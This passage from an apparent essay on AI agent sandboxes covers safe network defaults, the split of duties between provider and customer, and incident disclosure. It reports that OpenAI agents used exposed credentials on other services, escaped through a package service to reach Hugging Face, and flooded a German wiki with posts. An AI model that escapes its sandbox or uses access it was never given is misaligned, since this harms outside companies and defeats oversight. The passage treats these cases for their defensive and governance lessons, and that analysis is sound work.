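The customer knows what its application is for, so it has to decide which connections make sense. The provider can see patterns across all its customers and change a default for thousands of them at once. Monitoring is the hardest duty to divide, because Modal may have no right to read a customer's files, and an outgoing attack can look like an ordinary security test, especially when the customer is running one.

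Neither column covers OpenAI's share of the responsibility. Leaving an application unlocked is a mistake, but it doesn't give someone else's agent permission to use the application. According to Axios, OpenAI also said in an update that its models had found and used publicly exposed account credentials on other services in a small number of cases. Better habits among customers would have made the agents' work harder, but OpenAI still had to keep the agents off the internet.

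#### Would safer defaults shift the duties?

If Modal blocked outgoing traffic by default, customers would no longer have to remember to do it themselves. A customer could still open the network, but there would be a record of that choice. An application that only compiles and tests submitted code might never need the internet, so its network could stay blocked, and an intruder would have no easy way to reach another company from it.

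Customers who need the web would find the product more annoying, and some would allow every address just to make an error disappear. Safer defaults therefore do much less for people who change settings in a hurry than for people who never change them. Docker's default settings gave containers a network permission that exposed them to the 2020 Linux flaw. Brewer similarly warned that even a security team that had told staff to remove the permission might find it switched on again, because common troubleshooting tools need it.

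A provider could add a safeguard for the riskiest combination, an application that accepts code from strangers and can also reach the whole internet. It could ask for a second confirmation or make the permission expire after a day. Ordinary customers would rarely encounter either measure. Security researchers often would, but they are also the customers most likely to run attack code.

A company that runs its own agents in the sandbox it sells uses these defaults itself, so it should notice some of the annoying ones. But its engineers already know which settings are dangerous, so they won't make the same mistakes as a new customer. The company would learn more about those mistakes by watching a few newcomers set up a sandbox.

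### What should a company disclose?

Publishing a sandbox's design lets customers check specific claims about it, and other companies can fix the same mistakes when failures are published too. Anthropic's account of files leaving Cowork through an approved address was a warning to every rival with an allowlist. Attackers can also learn from such an account, so whether publishing it does more good than harm depends largely on whether the company has already fixed the flaw.

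OpenAI makes that distinction when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, it prefers to tell the vendor privately and avoids public bug trackers by default, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers know where to look. Once the fix is available, there is much less reason to keep the flaw secret, because attackers can often work it out from the new code.

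A description of a design can mislead when it leaves out how the company uses it. In a talk two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Bhardwaj presented microVMs as OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's later account of its research runs describes containers, so the July tests may not have used the design in the talk. Either way, the agents escaped through the package service, which stronger sandboxes would still have left open to them.

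Saying too little can damage a company's reputation unnecessarily. After OpenAI's first announcement, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that OpenAI appeared not to have monitored the environment at all. OpenAI hadn't answered The Stack's questions about monitoring. The later technical report showed that alerts had existed and that staff had let a test continue after one of them. This still reflects badly on OpenAI, but it requires a different fix. Keirstead also suggested keeping software packages in a read-only store so that agents never contact a live package service, and other labs could do the same.

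#### The wiki incident

A company can't be sure of keeping an incident secret, because agents leave traces on other people's systems. On 4 September 2026 researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report about DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, but the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on it. They reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode.

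OpenAI promised rules for such cases and published them 11 days later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish, but outsiders can compare its conduct in the next incident with the framework. The order of events also suggests that outside researchers can push a company to disclose sooner than it planned.

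#### Convenience against reputation

Companies have strong commercial reasons to loosen a sandbox. Users notice immediately when it blocks a website, but not when it prevents an attack. Anthropic writes that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, not using them means giving up so much that the decision leans heavily towards adoption, as long as the products can be made safe. But the company that earns money from adoption also judges whether the product is safe enough.

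Companies can put safety ahead of convenience. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release, and OpenAI accepted long delays to its research after July. Bhardwaj gave a commercial reason for caution in his talk: "you lose trust once and it's very hard to regain". He argued that clever engineering can hide a slow start but not a breach.

Large customers press vendors about security before anything has gone wrong. Corporate security teams asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't see inside Cowork, and Anthropic now advises other developers to prepare early for that question. Customers also often ask how to secure the outside tools that an agent connects to. Individual subscribers have the same problems but can't delay a contract over them.

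Buyers mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A bank will want to know whether another tenant could read its files, but has less reason to ask whether the sandbox could be used to attack a company like Hugging Face. The companies most exposed to an escaped agent may not be customers, so purchasing decisions put little pressure on a provider to protect them. Public incident reports matter more for these companies, as do quick private warnings to anyone whose systems an agent has touched.

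Outside testing can help if the company reports what the testers found. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences. The announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive praising OpenAI for setting an example, but a later report on the flaws found and how they were fixed would be much more useful to a buyer.

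The table applies the four decisions to three kinds of company.

| Decision | Cloud provider | Sandbox start-up | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system or two | Run ordinary internal work on the product before customers use it, and keep a way to switch back | Run its own agents as an ordinary customer, with emergency repair tools kept outside | Run employees' agents in the product and research agents on separate servers and networks |
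| Build or buy | Build, since it has the engineers and enough unrelated customers to share spare machines | Adopt an open isolation tool, and concentrate testing on its own control software | Rent for ordinary training exercises; keep hacking tests and the strongest unreleased models in-house |
| Who is responsible | Isolate tenants and choose safe defaults; leave customers to list the connections they need | The same, with extra checks on sandboxes that accept code from strangers and can reach the internet | Take responsibility for its agents wherever they run, including on a supplier's machines |
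| What to disclose | Protective settings, repaired flaws and how long repairs took | Which isolation tool runs each customer's code, and any failure that crossed between customers | Incidents that affected outsiders, early warnings that staff missed, and which safeguards were off |
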